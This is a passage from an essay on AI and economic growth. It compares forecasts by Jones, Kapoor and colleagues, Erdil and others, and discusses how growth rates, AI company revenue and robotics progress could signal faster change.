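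Jones thinks it makes sense to spend heavily on reducing such risks long before growth accelerates. In slides for a February 2026 talk, he notes that the United States effectively gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of 0.3 percent from Covid. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. That justifies spending around 5 percent of GDP a year for two decades.

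Jones acknowledges that the calculation leaves out how much risk the money would remove. He considers spending $100 billion a year, or a third of 1 percent of American GDP, easy to justify. His position is unusual in this debate because he expects a slow acceleration and still treats catastrophe as an urgent problem.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on the obstacles. In line with *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect human and organizational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do. They reject the view, which they attribute to many AI company leaders, that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks. They propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient, and they regard resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

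Their argument about economic growth over the next few years is the stronger one, because most firms with AI still use it in only a few business functions, and hospitals and courts cannot reorganize in a few months. Their view is weaker for AI research, because AI companies are relatively small and already use their own tools intensively. It is also weaker for deliberate harm, because someone attacking a hospital's computers doesn't need the agreement from staff, regulators and suppliers that the hospital needs to change how it works.

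Kokotajlo could therefore be right about when people might lose control of AI while Kapoor and colleagues are right about GDP. They disagree more directly about whether institutions will have time to adapt. The case for resilience holds whoever is right, because backup systems and better-protected laboratories would help against human attackers as well as AI systems.

### What slow growth says about the next ten years

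The economy is growing about 2 percent a year, so today's AI has not transformed it. That growth rate is very weak evidence for or against Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, in which the paths to explosion, very fast growth and near-stagnation look alike for about 75 years.

Growth figures would give only a little warning of a faster change. Suppose growth starts at 2 percent now and follows a hyperbola that reaches 30 percent in ten years. Growth would be 2.8 percent after three years, which would be easy to mistake for an ordinary boom, almost 4 percent after five years, and about 8 percent after eight. Anyone who waited for growth faster than any rich country has had recently would have only a few years left to respond.

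Ten more years of 2 percent growth would be strong evidence against some forecasts. For Bayesian Investor's forecast of at least 30 percent growth by 2040 to come true, the rate would then have to rise fifteenfold in four years. Slow growth would hardly affect Erdil's median date for full automation, because growth in the models can accelerate after machines are able to do everything. It also wouldn't rule out the loss of control that Kokotajlo forecasts, although people would presumably have noticed that in other ways.

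Other evidence could settle parts of the question sooner. If the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled every year from its July 2026 level, it would reach 1 percent of world output in about two years and 10 percent in a little over four. If it levelled off well below 1 percent, AI would probably not be replacing much human work. Evidence about physical work could come even earlier. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If it still can't do such simple tasks by then, a general-purpose robot workforce around 2030 would be very unlikely.
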